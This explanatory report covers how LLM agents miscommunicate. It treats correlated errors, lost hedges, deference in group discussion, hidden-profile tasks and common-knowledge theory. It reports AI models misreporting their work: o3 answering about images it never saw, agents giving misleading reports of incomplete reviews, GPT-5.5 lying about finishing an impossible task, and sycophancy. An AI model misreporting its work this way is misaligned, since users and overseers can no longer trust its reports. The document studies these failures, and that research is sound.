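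In an extreme case, OpenAI removed the images from a test, and o3 usually answered as if it had seen them. A newer model did this much less often, which shows that models can learn to report missing information. But a missing image is easier to detect than the missing detail in "the interface we settled on", which looks complete to a reader who already has an interface in mind.

*Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy, 2025) gives a subtler example. A group sees four cards (D, A, 4 and 7) and must turn over as few as possible to test the rule that a vowel on one side means an even number on the other. The right choice is A and 7. An agent recommends turning over the odd number but doesn't mention leaving the even one alone, so its partner turns over A, 7 and 4. The partner has followed the whole recommendation, and both agents could honestly say they agree.

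In general, the chance that a conversation leads to some action *a* depends on both parties:

P(*a*) = Σ P(sender proposes *a′*) × P(receiver turns *a′* into *a*)

The sum runs over every proposal *a′* the sender might make. Nath and colleagues argue that common training methods improve the sender's proposals but ignore how receivers reinterpret them. In their simulations, an agent that allowed for reinterpretation led groups to more correct solutions than conventionally trained agents. This result supports their account of how messages go wrong, but it is not direct evidence that unnoticed gaps make agents overstate their agreement.

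The sender can also leave out the one thing its partner needs. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, gave one agent an error code and another a manual with a yes-or-no entry for each code. Two Qwen models passed on the code and answered all 100 cases correctly. Gemma-4-E4B, a smaller model, left it out in 32 of 50 exchanges but still got 35 answers right. A pair that was right whenever the code arrived and guessed otherwise would get about 34 right on average (18 + 16). A user who saw only the right answers would not know how often the code had been left out.

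### Losing qualifications along the way

Qualifications are easy to cut from a summary because the sentence still makes sense without them. Suppose the shop's subagent had written, "The 12 parser tests pass, but I couldn't find the others." If the orchestrator shortens this to "Tests pass", the user can't tell from the summary that the subagent couldn't find some of the tests. If each handoff kept a given warning 80% of the time, only about half of such warnings would survive three handoffs (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

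There is little direct evidence on what happens to hedges when agents pass claims along a chain. In the closest test, Chen and colleagues found that when a user ignored a proposal, personal assistants usually saved it as confirmed information. Anthropic's admission that Opus 5 can relay subagents' claims without verifying them is also consistent with hedges being lost, but the subagents may never have hedged those claims.

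Chu and Shen measured a related loss that occurs when agents send probabilities instead of the evidence behind them. Suppose one agent knows which of two equally likely connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. When asked for the chance that the two match, each agent answers 50%. Both answers are perfectly calibrated, but the receiver can't use them to work out whether the connectors match. If the agents had sent the connector types, the receiver would have known for certain.

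The loss is the extra uncertainty that remains when the receiver gets only probabilities:

Loss = *H*(outcome | probabilities) − *H*(outcome | evidence)

*H* is the uncertainty that remains, measured in bits. In the connector example, the loss is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is the whole answer to a yes-or-no question. In a larger test with several product requirements, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 right answers out of 60, while forwarding the specifications gave all 60. The Qwen models had stated their individual probabilities exactly, so better calibration would not have helped. Probabilities were enough in another task, where separate sensors gave independent readings of the same machine.

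These results show that a message's format can destroy information, but not that relaying makes agents overconfident. In the connector example, the agents sound less certain than their combined evidence justifies. Relaying inflates confidence only if agents drop warnings more often than they drop the claims those warnings qualify, which is plausible but needs a direct test.

### Which predictions have researchers tested?

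The causes lead to different expectations about when overclaiming and false agreement should become less common.

| Cause | More capable agent | Different partner model | Changed grader |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Reward for convincing reports | Persists where work is hard to check | Little change | Falls if accurate disclosure pays |
| Giving way to others | Persists if training still favours agreement | Varies with the partner's answers and confidence | Falls if unjustified agreement costs points |
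| Taking on a partner's role | Falls only if the agent keeps its role better | Varies with the partner's style | Falls if training covers unfamiliar roles |
| Filling gaps | Persists if the agent can't infer the missing fact | Falls if both make the same assumptions | Falls if asking questions pays |
| Losing qualifications | Persists if the message has no room for them | Varies with what the partner passes on | Falls if the grader compares the summary with the original |

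Changing the grader has the best support. Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments confirm that the reward can determine whether a small model makes false claims, and the o3 experiment shows that beliefs about the reward matter in a large one. OpenAI used a measure of sycophancy as a reward signal when training GPT-5, and the main chat model's score fell to 0.052, from 0.145 for GPT-4o. That test measured sycophancy toward users, not other agents, and again compared two models that differed in other ways. Shekkizhar and colleagues propose training on conversations between agents but did not try it.

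Greater capability doesn't reliably help. In the file reviews that Smyth and colleagues ran, GPT-5.6-sol touched every file in 41% of runs, compared with 22% for GPT-5.6-luna. But when their reviews were incomplete, their reports were misleading about equally often (95% and 96%). *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that, in a test by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of capability, because the models' training may also have differed. The echoing results come closer because they varied reasoning effort within the same models, and they show almost no benefit from more effort.

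The effect of changing the partner is much less clear. On Yao and colleagues' academic questions, mixed pairs of Qwen and Llama failed to settle on the right answer in 55.3% of the relevant cases, compared with about 62% for pairs of the same model. This gap may reflect differences in the models' knowledge rather than less deference. The main echoing rates combine all three seller models, so they don't show which partners made echoing more likely.

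If gap-filling causes false agreement, two copies of one model should instead misunderstand each other less often than a mixed pair, even if they share more mistakes about the facts. This is because they should tend to read an ambiguous word alike. A developer could test this by giving same-model and mixed pairs the same incomplete prompts, then asking each agent separately what it would do.

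## What happens when the receiver takes stated confidence at face value?

A receiver that takes stated confidence at face value usually ends up too sure. Adding more agents can make this worse, because the receiver counts their reports as separate evidence even though the agents often make the same mistakes. Agents also give up correct answers after reading what their peers wrote, and groups of agents often settle on a choice before any of them has mentioned the facts against it. Sharing confidence can still help if the stated confidence is accurate and the agents make different mistakes.

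### Combining two reports of 90%

Suppose the shop's orchestrator starts from even odds on whether the parser causes the crash. It asks two agents, and both answer, "Yes, 90% sure."

The orchestrator can combine the answers with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the starting odds by the strength of each piece of evidence. A calibrated 90% is worth odds of 9 to 1. If the agents' errors are independent, the combined odds are:

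(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.9 / 0.1) = 81 to 1

That is a probability of 81/82, or 98.8%.

Now suppose that such claims are right only 70% of the time. Each report is then worth odds of 7 to 3, and the combined odds are:

(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 5.4 to 1

The probability falls to 84.5%. If both agents also rely on the same faulty information, such as a misleading comment in the code, the second report adds no evidence and the probability stays at 70%. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves more generally that when models' errors are perfectly correlated, a vote among them is no more accurate than one model, however many take part.

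Most real cases lie somewhere between independence and a fully shared error. Error correlation, written *ρ*, is 0 when two agents' mistakes are independent and 1 when they always get the same questions wrong. If both agents are right with probability *a* on a yes-or-no question, the chance that they are right when they agree is:

P(right | agree) = (*a*² + *ρa*(1 − *a*)) / (*a*² + (1 − *a*)² + 2*ρa*(1 − *a*))

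| How good the two reports of 90% really are | Chance that the shared answer is right |
| :- | :- |
| Right 90% of the time, independent errors | 98.8% |
| Right 70% of the time, independent errors | 84.5% |
| Right 70% of the time, error correlation of 0.6 | 74.0% |
| Right 70% of the time, identical errors | 70.0% |

With a correlation of 0.6, an orchestrator that trusted both agents' stated confidence would be about 25 points too confident. With a single report it would be 20 points too confident, so asking a second agent would make its estimate worse.

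### How often do models make the same mistake?

An error correlation of 0.6 is realistic for some of the strongest models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 71% of the time on average, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.60. A majority vote among the three was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than the average judge.

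The same three models were right 91% to 93% of the time on 400 pairs from a general test, but their errors were still highly correlated (0.56). They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 provide about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. This figure doesn't predict how accurate their vote will be. On this test, the three-model vote was right 93.3% of the time.

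Choosing models from different companies did little to make their errors more independent. The average correlation between errors was 0.42 for leading models from different companies and 0.40 for Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open-weight one, but the small models were much less accurate. A group of 11 judges of both kinds provided as much information as about 3.8 independent judges, but its vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the vote of the three leading models.

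Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in a much larger set of 71 models, using multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors.

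Comparing models' agreement on wrong answers with random picking overstates how closely their errors are linked, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how strongly each wrong answer attracted other models and subtracted that effect. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, the remaining agreement on wrong answers averaged about 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Pairs of models whose writing differed most in structure had about half as much of this agreement as the most similar pairs. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) also reports modest agreement beyond chance, at 10 to 12 percentage points, and found it was no smaller for models from different families.

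The correction is useful for a developer deciding which models to combine. An orchestrator that has just received two matching answers needs something closer to the uncorrected figure, because a tempting wrong answer misleads it as badly as a flaw specific to those two models.

Mistakes in the tests inflate these figures somewhat. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found questions on which all or nearly all of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer because the question was flawed.

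Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often failed to select it.

Sometimes none of the agents' answers is right. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems, and every model failed on the same 17 (5.2%). An estimate based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted only about 2%. A developer who has measured the correlation between every pair can therefore still underestimate how often the whole group will be wrong, although this evidence rests on only 17 problems.

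### When peers overturn a right answer

When agents read one another's answers before replying, their reports are no longer independent, and their stated confidence tends to rise. Each agent must also decide whether to change its own answer.

Giving way can be sensible. Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and two equally good peers both disagree with it. If all three make independent errors, the odds that the agent is right are:

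(7/3) × (3/7) × (3/7) = 3/7

The agent's answer then has a 30% chance of being right, so it should switch. But if the two peers always make the same errors, they count as one, and the chance is 50%. The agent therefore needs to know how its peers reached their answers as well as how many of them disagree.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested what agents do in this position. They formed groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, all small models by current standards. Each agent first answered alone, then read the others' answers and reasoning in two further rounds and could revise its own. A majority vote decided the group's answer. Ten combinations of models each answered samples of 100 questions on common sense, academic subjects and school mathematics, and the researchers repeated each test five times.

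Discussion lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common sense. Many of the differences were small, but the largest was 12 points. Most agents that started out wrong stayed wrong, and more agents switched from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

Weaker peers could lower the accuracy of a stronger model's group. GPT-4o-mini got 82.6% of the academic questions right on its own, and Mistral got 34.0%. A group of one GPT-4o-mini and two Mistrals scored 65.8% when they voted on their initial answers and 58.8% after discussion.

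Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when none of their peers shared it. Wynn and colleagues told the agents they would earn a payoff for being correct and instructed them to maximise it. This didn't significantly reduce switches from right to wrong answers, and in many cases it made them more common.

These results seem to conflict with those of Pitre and colleagues, whose groups switched from wrong to right far more often than from right to wrong. The studies used different models and questions, and Pitre and colleagues compared each group's initial majority with its final answer, while Wynn and colleagues counted changes by individual agents. Discussion can probably help or hurt, depending on the agents and the question.

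The agents in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* exchanged reasons but not confidence scores. The experiment therefore shows that they gave way to peers, but it doesn't test the effect of stated confidence. The prompt also asked agents to use their peers' reasoning as "additional advice", which may have encouraged them to change their answers. *SLMJury* (2026) describes something closer to the effect of confidence. When small models judged whether answers were correct, a model that had been right could adopt another's confident wrong verdict after a round of critique. Voting barely helped there either, as the best jury of three was only 0.06 points more accurate than the best single judge.

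### When each agent holds part of the evidence

Agents should gain most from talking when each one knows something the others don't. Social psychologists have tested this in people since the 1980s with tasks called hidden profiles. Each member of a group receives some facts that everyone shares, which favour a wrong choice, and some private facts. The right choice becomes clear only when the members combine their private facts.

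Li, Naito and Shirado built 65 such tasks for agents in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026). In one, four agents must choose where to send people in an emergency. All four know that West City and East Town have supplies or shelter, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river level is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a massive fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves North Hill. No agent knows that the others have different information.

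Li and colleagues ran the tasks with 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time on average. When the researchers divided the facts among agents, accuracy after discussion was 30.1%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%, 31 points below its score with all the facts. A model that did well working alone did not necessarily do well in a group, and versions of GPT-5 did little better in groups than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

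The agents failed mostly because they didn't share facts, rather than because they misunderstood them. When every agent had to reveal everything it knew in its first message, accuracy on 18 of the tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without this requirement, weaker groups tended to agree early, with messages such as "I agree—let's choose East Town".

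Asking agents to share information worked less well than giving them a short routine to follow. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 groups scored 36.7% with a warning that their information might differ and 46.7% with an instruction to share everything. On the set of 18 tasks, GPT-4.1 groups reached 80.0% with the routine. Each agent stated one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong, then summed up the evidence before voting.

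Discussion raised accuracy by about 35 points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. Each group size had its own set of tasks, as few as five for the larger groups, so part of this difference may come from the tasks.

Human groups also struggle when members don't have all the facts. In three of the tasks, people chose correctly 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% afterwards, compared with 60.4% when everyone had all the facts. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), which found that groups spend much more time discussing facts that everyone knows than facts that only one member knows.

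Hidden-profile tasks are designed so that the shared facts always favor a wrong option, and the researchers kept a generated task only if agents nearly always failed it before talking to each other. The 30.1% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often groups of agents fail in ordinary work, but it does show that matching reports can be weak evidence. Four agents that have read the same misleading facts may each be 90% sure of the same option. If the choice is between two options, an orchestrator that treated the four reports as independent would give that option a 99.98% probability, even though all four rest on the same facts.

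### Scepticism and trust

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a similar experiment on newer models, all versions of Claude. Groups of four agents chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring or buying property, with the decisive facts divided among them. Each model played 400 rounds. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of rounds, while groups of the other models did so in 17% to 36%. Guessing would have been right half the time, so most models did worse with the shared facts than they would have with no information.

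In another test, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using partly overlapping reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable, and it could discover the lying only by noticing that that scout's reports contradicted the others. When that rate was higher, Mythos 5's route choices stayed near 85% accurate, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

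Anthropic argues that these tests require opposite behaviour. An agent that believes every report will follow the liar, while an agent that distrusts any report that contradicts the others will ignore the one colleague who has the decisive fact. Making agents more sceptical in general would therefore reduce the first kind of error but increase the second.

This is a good argument against a blanket instruction such as "question what other agents tell you". It doesn't show that a model must give up one ability to gain the other, because Mythos 5 did best on both tests. A model can improve on both by getting better at telling good reports from bad ones.

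Li and colleagues came closer to testing a blanket change directly when they told one of four agents to argue against the others. GPT-4.1 groups improved from 23.3% to 49.2%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash groups fell from 88.9% to 30.6%. Their results also suggest that trust wasn't the main obstacle in hidden profiles, since agents nearly always chose correctly once all the facts were shared. But the agents in that test shared their facts at the start, and a fact that comes up after three colleagues have agreed may be harder to accept.

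### How people read a model's confidence

People face the same problem when an agent reports to them, and they respond to features of the report that have little to do with its accuracy. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed participants the answers models gave to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, with explanations, and had them judge how likely each answer was to be right.

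The researchers compared these judgements with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. They call the difference the calibration gap. With the models' usual explanations, people overestimated how often the answers were right. Their judgements also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence did, a difference the researchers call the discrimination gap.

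Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. So the shop's subagent could make its report more convincing just by describing the parser in more words.

Both gaps narrowed when the researchers changed the explanations so that phrases such as "I am not sure" matched the model's internal confidence. That confidence contained useful information that the model's usual explanations didn't convey.

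Expressing doubt can also help people use an answer better. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Sunnie Kim, Vera Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers, apparently because they followed fewer of its mistakes, though they still followed some. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

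Because training on human ratings tends to discourage hedges, it may remove the very phrases that would have protected an agent's users.

### When sharing confidence helps

The risks don't mean that agents should keep their confidence to themselves. Suppose two agents with independent errors disagree on a yes-or-no question, one with a calibrated 90% and the other with a calibrated 60%. Without the numbers, the orchestrator might as well toss a coin. With them, the odds in favour of the first agent's answer are:

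(0.9 / 0.1) / (0.6 / 0.4) = 6 to 1

The orchestrator can follow the first agent and expect to be right about 86% of the time.

Pairs of people can gain in the same way. In *Optimally Interacting Minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) showed two people a pair of brief displays, one of which contained a slightly stronger target. Each person decided privately which display it was in. If they disagreed, they talked and reached a joint decision. When partners were similarly good at the task, they did better together than the better partner did alone. Pairs who couldn't talk to each other gained nothing.

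The results fitted a simple model in which partners share how confident they are on each trial. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ measure how well each partner can detect the target, the pair's sensitivity is:

*s*<sub>pair</sub> = (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / √2

When two equally sensitive partners share their confidence, the pair is about 41% more sensitive than either alone. The pair beats its better member only if the weaker partner is at least about 41% (√2 − 1) as sensitive as the stronger one. Below that, the pair does worse than the better partner alone, because the weaker partner's confidence counts for too much. Pairs with very different abilities did in fact do worse than their better member.

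If an overconfident weak model and a strong one both report 90% confidence, an orchestrator that takes those reports at face value will give them equal weight. Correcting each model's confidence before sharing it would reduce this problem, if the correction also works on new tasks.

The formula also assumes that chance errors in one person's perception are independent of those in the other's, which is less likely to hold for agents than for the people in this experiment. Two equally sensitive partners whose errors have correlation *r* become more sensitive by a factor of √(2 / (1 + *r*)). The gain is only about 15% at a correlation of 0.5, and there is none at 1. Leading models that share many of their mistakes therefore gain less from working together, even if their confidence is perfectly calibrated.

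Some evidence suggests that agents can benefit when these conditions hold. Exchanging probabilities was enough in Chu and Shen's sensor task, but in a hidden profile, like their connector example, agents need to share the facts themselves.

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) tested a system that adjusts how much six agents trust one another over five rounds of discussion. The share of unsupported false claims fell from 11.8% to 7.2%, and factual accuracy rose from 81.2% to 86.7%. But the system also checked claims against outside sources and cut off unreliable agents, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from adjusting trust.

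## Can exchanging confirmations establish shared understanding?

Confirmations can make two agents surer that a message arrived, but they do little to show that both agents read it the same way. Confirmations sent over an unreliable channel never produce complete mutual certainty even that the message arrived. Agents can often act without that certainty if each has good enough reason to expect the other to act too. The theory comes from economics and computer science, and most of it is older than language models.

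### What common knowledge requires

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) defines a fact as common knowledge between two people when both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, built up the same idea in steps for groups of any size. If *E*φ means "everyone knows φ" and *E*²φ means "everyone knows that everyone knows φ", common knowledge is the whole unending series:

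*C*φ = *E*φ and *E*²φ and *E*³φ and …

Distributed knowledge is the lowest level on their scale. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything the members know could work it out. Suppose the shop's orchestrator knows that the invoicing code needs a blank, and the subagent knows that the parser now produces an error message. They have distributed knowledge that invoicing will fail, although neither knows it.

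Halpern and Moses use an old puzzle to show that the higher steps matter. Two children in a group, Alice and Bob, have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see every forehead except their own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any child can prove that their own forehead is muddy.

Every child could already see some mud before the announcement, but Alice didn't know that Bob could. She thought she might be clean, in which case Bob would have seen no mud at all. After the announcement, both answer "no" to the first question. Bob's "no" shows Alice that he can see mud on someone else, which must be her, and Bob reasons the same way, so both answer "yes" the second time. If the father had whispered the same sentence to each child without the others noticing, it would not have helped.

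When an orchestrator briefs two subagents separately, each gets the text, but neither can know that the other got it too. Drawing on Clark and Marshall, Halpern and Moses describe two ways for a group to get common knowledge. Its members can witness something together, or they can belong to a community that shares it, as licensed drivers share the meaning of a red light. For agents, the closest equivalent to belonging to such a community is receiving standing instructions that every agent gets before it starts, if the instructions also state that everyone receives them.

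### Two generals and a messenger

The coordinated attack problem shows how hard it is to get common knowledge by sending messages. Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hills. They will win if they attack at the same time, but either will lose if it attacks alone. The generals can communicate only through a messenger, who may get lost or captured, and neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will.

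General A sends the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. The acknowledgement also arrives, but B doesn't know that, and B knows that A won't attack without it. A could acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then A wouldn't know whether that message arrived. Each delivery adds one level of knowledge, but the generals need infinitely many levels to coordinate their attack.

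Halpern and Moses prove that no number of messages is enough to coordinate the attack. Suppose some number were enough, and take the smallest. It must be at least one, because without any messages B never hears of the plan. Whoever sends the last message has to attack without knowing whether it arrived. The generals only ever attack together, so the other general must attack even if that message is lost. The last message was therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that the number was the smallest.

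They also prove more generally that if messages can always fail to arrive, exchanging them can't make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have become common knowledge anyway. Guaranteed delivery doesn't solve the problem if the timing is uncertain. When a message arrives either at once or after a delay of *ε* seconds, each further level of "the sender knows that the receiver knows" takes another *ε* seconds. Common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so it is never reached. A shared clock and a timestamp on the message would solve this timing problem.

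Taken strictly, these results also rule out common knowledge of anything new between people, because listeners never understand an announcement at exactly the same instant. People and computers still coordinate because few jobs need guaranteed simultaneous action. Halpern and Moses point out that the generals could easily follow a plan in which, if one attacks, the other very probably does too.

### The electronic mail game

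Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, replaced the demand for certainty with gains, losses and probabilities. In a version of his game adapted to the shop, one agent looks after the parser and another the invoicing code, and the shop may move to a new date format tonight. If the owner has approved the format and both agents switch, they gain 1. An agent that switches alone loses 9, and an agent that doesn't switch loses nothing. Without approval, switching never gains anything. The probability of approval is below one half, and only the parser agent hears about it.

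When approval comes, the parser agent's computer automatically sends a message. The invoicing agent's computer automatically replies, the first computer acknowledges the reply, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, so the computers send 100 messages on average. Each agent then sees how many messages its own computer sent and decides whether to switch.

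Suppose the parser agent's last message went unanswered. Either the message got lost, which has probability *ε*, or it arrived and the reply got lost, which has probability (1 − *ε*)*ε*. The chance that the message itself got lost is therefore:

*ε* / (*ε* + (1 − *ε*)*ε*) = 1 / (2 − *ε*)

Suppose each message independently has a 1% chance of being lost, and the recipient confirms every message it receives. An agent that sends a message can be 99% sure that it will arrive. If no confirmation comes back, the agent should put the chance that its message was lost at 50.3%.

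Even after 50 successful exchanges, uncertainty about whether the fifty-first succeeded can keep both agents from switching. An invoicing agent that has received nothing concludes that there was almost certainly no approval, so it doesn't switch. A parser agent that has sent one message and received no reply assigns a 50.3% chance that its partner received nothing, so it doesn't switch either. An invoicing agent that has sent one reply and heard nothing more assigns a 50.3% chance that the parser agent never received that reply, so it also doesn't switch. The same reasoning applies at every later step. If both agents reason this way and expect each other to, they never switch, however many messages arrive.

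Rubinstein presented this as a paradox, and few people would follow the argument through a hundred steps. But according to *Faulty Communication*, the argument still holds with more realistic message timing and in some games with more than two players.

The agents can escape the problem by sending fewer messages. Suppose the computer sends one message and no replies. The parser agent is 99% sure that it arrived, so if the invoicing agent switches whenever it gets the message, the parser agent's expected gain from switching is:

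0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 9 = 0.90

An invoicing agent that gets the message knows about the approval and can expect the parser agent to switch. So when approval comes, both switch 99% of the time. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) describes another solution, in which a mediator informs both players in the same way. They can then coordinate if messages fail rarely enough, with the acceptable failure rate depending on the gains and losses.

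### How sure is sure enough?

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, showed that high enough shared belief can replace common knowledge. An event is common *p*-belief when each person puts its probability at *p* or higher, each is also at least that sure that all the others do, and the same holds at every further level. When *p* is 1, this is essentially common knowledge.

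How high *p* must be depends on what the agents could win or lose. If an agent gives its partner a probability *q* of acting, it should act when:

*q* × 1 − (1 − *q*) × 9 ≥ 0

That requires *q* to be at least 0.9. If acting alone cost only 1, a probability of 0.5 would be enough.

With only one message, the approval is common 0.99-belief whenever the message arrives, well above the threshold. With automatic replies, the approval is never common *p*-belief for any *p* above one half. At the earliest point where the agents might switch, one of them would think the other was more likely than not still a step behind. Even a hundred confirmations add many levels of knowledge without producing the shared belief the agents need.

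An agent that is overconfident about its partner may act even when the partner's actual probability of acting is below the threshold. Suppose an agent gains 1 if both act and loses 9 if it acts alone. If it is 95% sure that its partner will act, it expects to gain 0.5 (0.95 − 0.45). But if such partners act only 70% of the time, it loses 2 on average (0.7 − 2.7). If it lost only 1 by acting alone, the same agent would be right to act and would gain 0.4 on average. The harm from a given amount of overconfidence therefore depends on the loss from acting alone.

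### Equal confidence with unshared evidence

Agents could try to settle a question by telling each other how sure they are. Aumann proved that two people with the same prior must have equal posteriors for an event if those posteriors are common knowledge. A prior is the probability someone gives an event before receiving any private information, and a posterior is the probability afterwards.

The proof is short. Let *C* be the set of all situations that are still possible given what is common knowledge. The first person's private information divides *C* into groups, and because her posterior *q*₁ is common knowledge, it must be the same in every group. It must therefore also be the average over the whole of *C*. The second person's information divides *C* differently, but the same argument applies to his posterior *q*₂. Both averages are the probability of the same event, over the same set,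 under the same prior:

*q*₁ = P(event | *C*) = *q*₂

Two people can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. Aumann's counterexample works with four equally likely cards, numbered 1 to 4. Ann and Ben each estimate the chance that the drawn card is a 1 or a 4. Ann learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and Ben learns only whether it is the 4. The card is the 1, so Ann's estimate is 1/2 and Ben's is 1/3. Each can work out the other's estimate. But the estimates are not common knowledge, because Ben thinks the card might be the 3, in which case Ann would not know whether his estimate was 1/3 or 1.

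Saying the figures aloud resolves the difference. When Ben says "1/3", Ann learns nothing new, but it becomes public that the card isn't the 4. Ann then repeats "1/2". If she had held a high card, she would now have known it was the 3 and said "0", so Ben learns that the card is low and moves to 1/2. The repeated statement carried information here because Ann would have said something else in other circumstances.

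Monderer and Samet showed that if the posteriors are only common *p*-belief, they can't differ by more than 2(1 − *p*). *A Note on Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs* (Neeman, 1993) halved that limit to 1 − *p*, or 10 percentage points when *p* is 0.9.

Two people can agree on a probability without having pooled what they know. Suppose two fair coins are flipped, each person sees a different one, and both estimate the probability that the coins match. Each will say 50% whichever side came up, and both know this, so their agreement is common knowledge. They could repeat "50%" forever without learning anything, although their combined observations would settle the question. If either said "mine is heads", the other would know whether the coins match.

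*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) uses an equivalent example and proves that agreement does imply accuracy if the two parties' information overlaps so that learning what one party knows is worth less to someone who already knows what the other knows. The coins are the opposite case, because seeing one coin is worth nothing alone but gives the whole answer to someone who has seen the other. Chu and Shen's connectors, where two agents each reported a correct 50%, have the same structure as the coins.

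Such cases may be unusual. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, found that they almost never arise in their model, where exchanging posteriors leads in one step to the same result as exchanging the information itself. This result depends on reporting exact probabilities. If one coin came up heads 50.1% of the time, the person who saw the other coin would say 50.1% after seeing heads and 49.9% after seeing tails, which would reveal what she saw. An agent that rounded both figures to 50% would not reveal which side it had seen.

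A posterior also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. In Aumann's example, two people start with no idea how biased a coin is and estimate the chance that the next toss is heads. Someone who has seen one toss, a head, should say 2/3, and so should someone who has seen three heads and a tail. A listener who hears only "2/3" can't tell whether the speaker has seen one toss or four.

### A confirmation of a misread message

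The generals' problem concerns lost messages. It assumes that any message that arrives means the same thing to both generals. Suppose the messenger never fails, but general A uses "dawn" to mean sunrise and general B uses it to mean first light. Every acknowledgement arrives and both generals are certain of the plan, but they attack half an hour apart.

Between software agents, misreading is often a more serious risk than lost messages, because the surrounding program can usually deliver a prompt reliably and raise an error if no reply arrives. Halpern and Moses note that processors whose knowledge is the contents of a shared memory have common knowledge of whatever any of them knows. For language models, however, the shared memory contains text, which they can interpret differently. The shop's orchestrator and subagent could both read "keep the interface we settled on" in the same file,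 each aware that the other had read it, and still disagree about what the interface includes. Abbaschian warns that confirming understanding can certify such a divergence instead of resolving it.

Bayes' rule shows how little a confirmation may be worth. Suppose an orchestrator starts out 80% sure that a subagent shares its reading of the interface. A subagent that shares it says "agreed" 99% of the time. One that doesn't is unaware of the difference, and says "agreed" 95% of the time. After hearing "agreed", the orchestrator should believe that the reading is shared with probability:

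(0.8 × 0.99) / (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.81

Now suppose the orchestrator asks what the parser should pass on when the delivery date is missing, and compares the subagent's answer with its own. If the answers match 95% of the time when the reading is shared and 30% of the time when it isn't, a match gives:

(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30) ≈ 0.93

| What the orchestrator learns | Chance if the reading is shared | Chance if it isn't | Belief, starting from 0.80 |
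| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| The subagent says "agreed" | 99% | 95% | 0.81 |
| The subagent doesn't say "agreed" | 1% | 5% | 0.44 |
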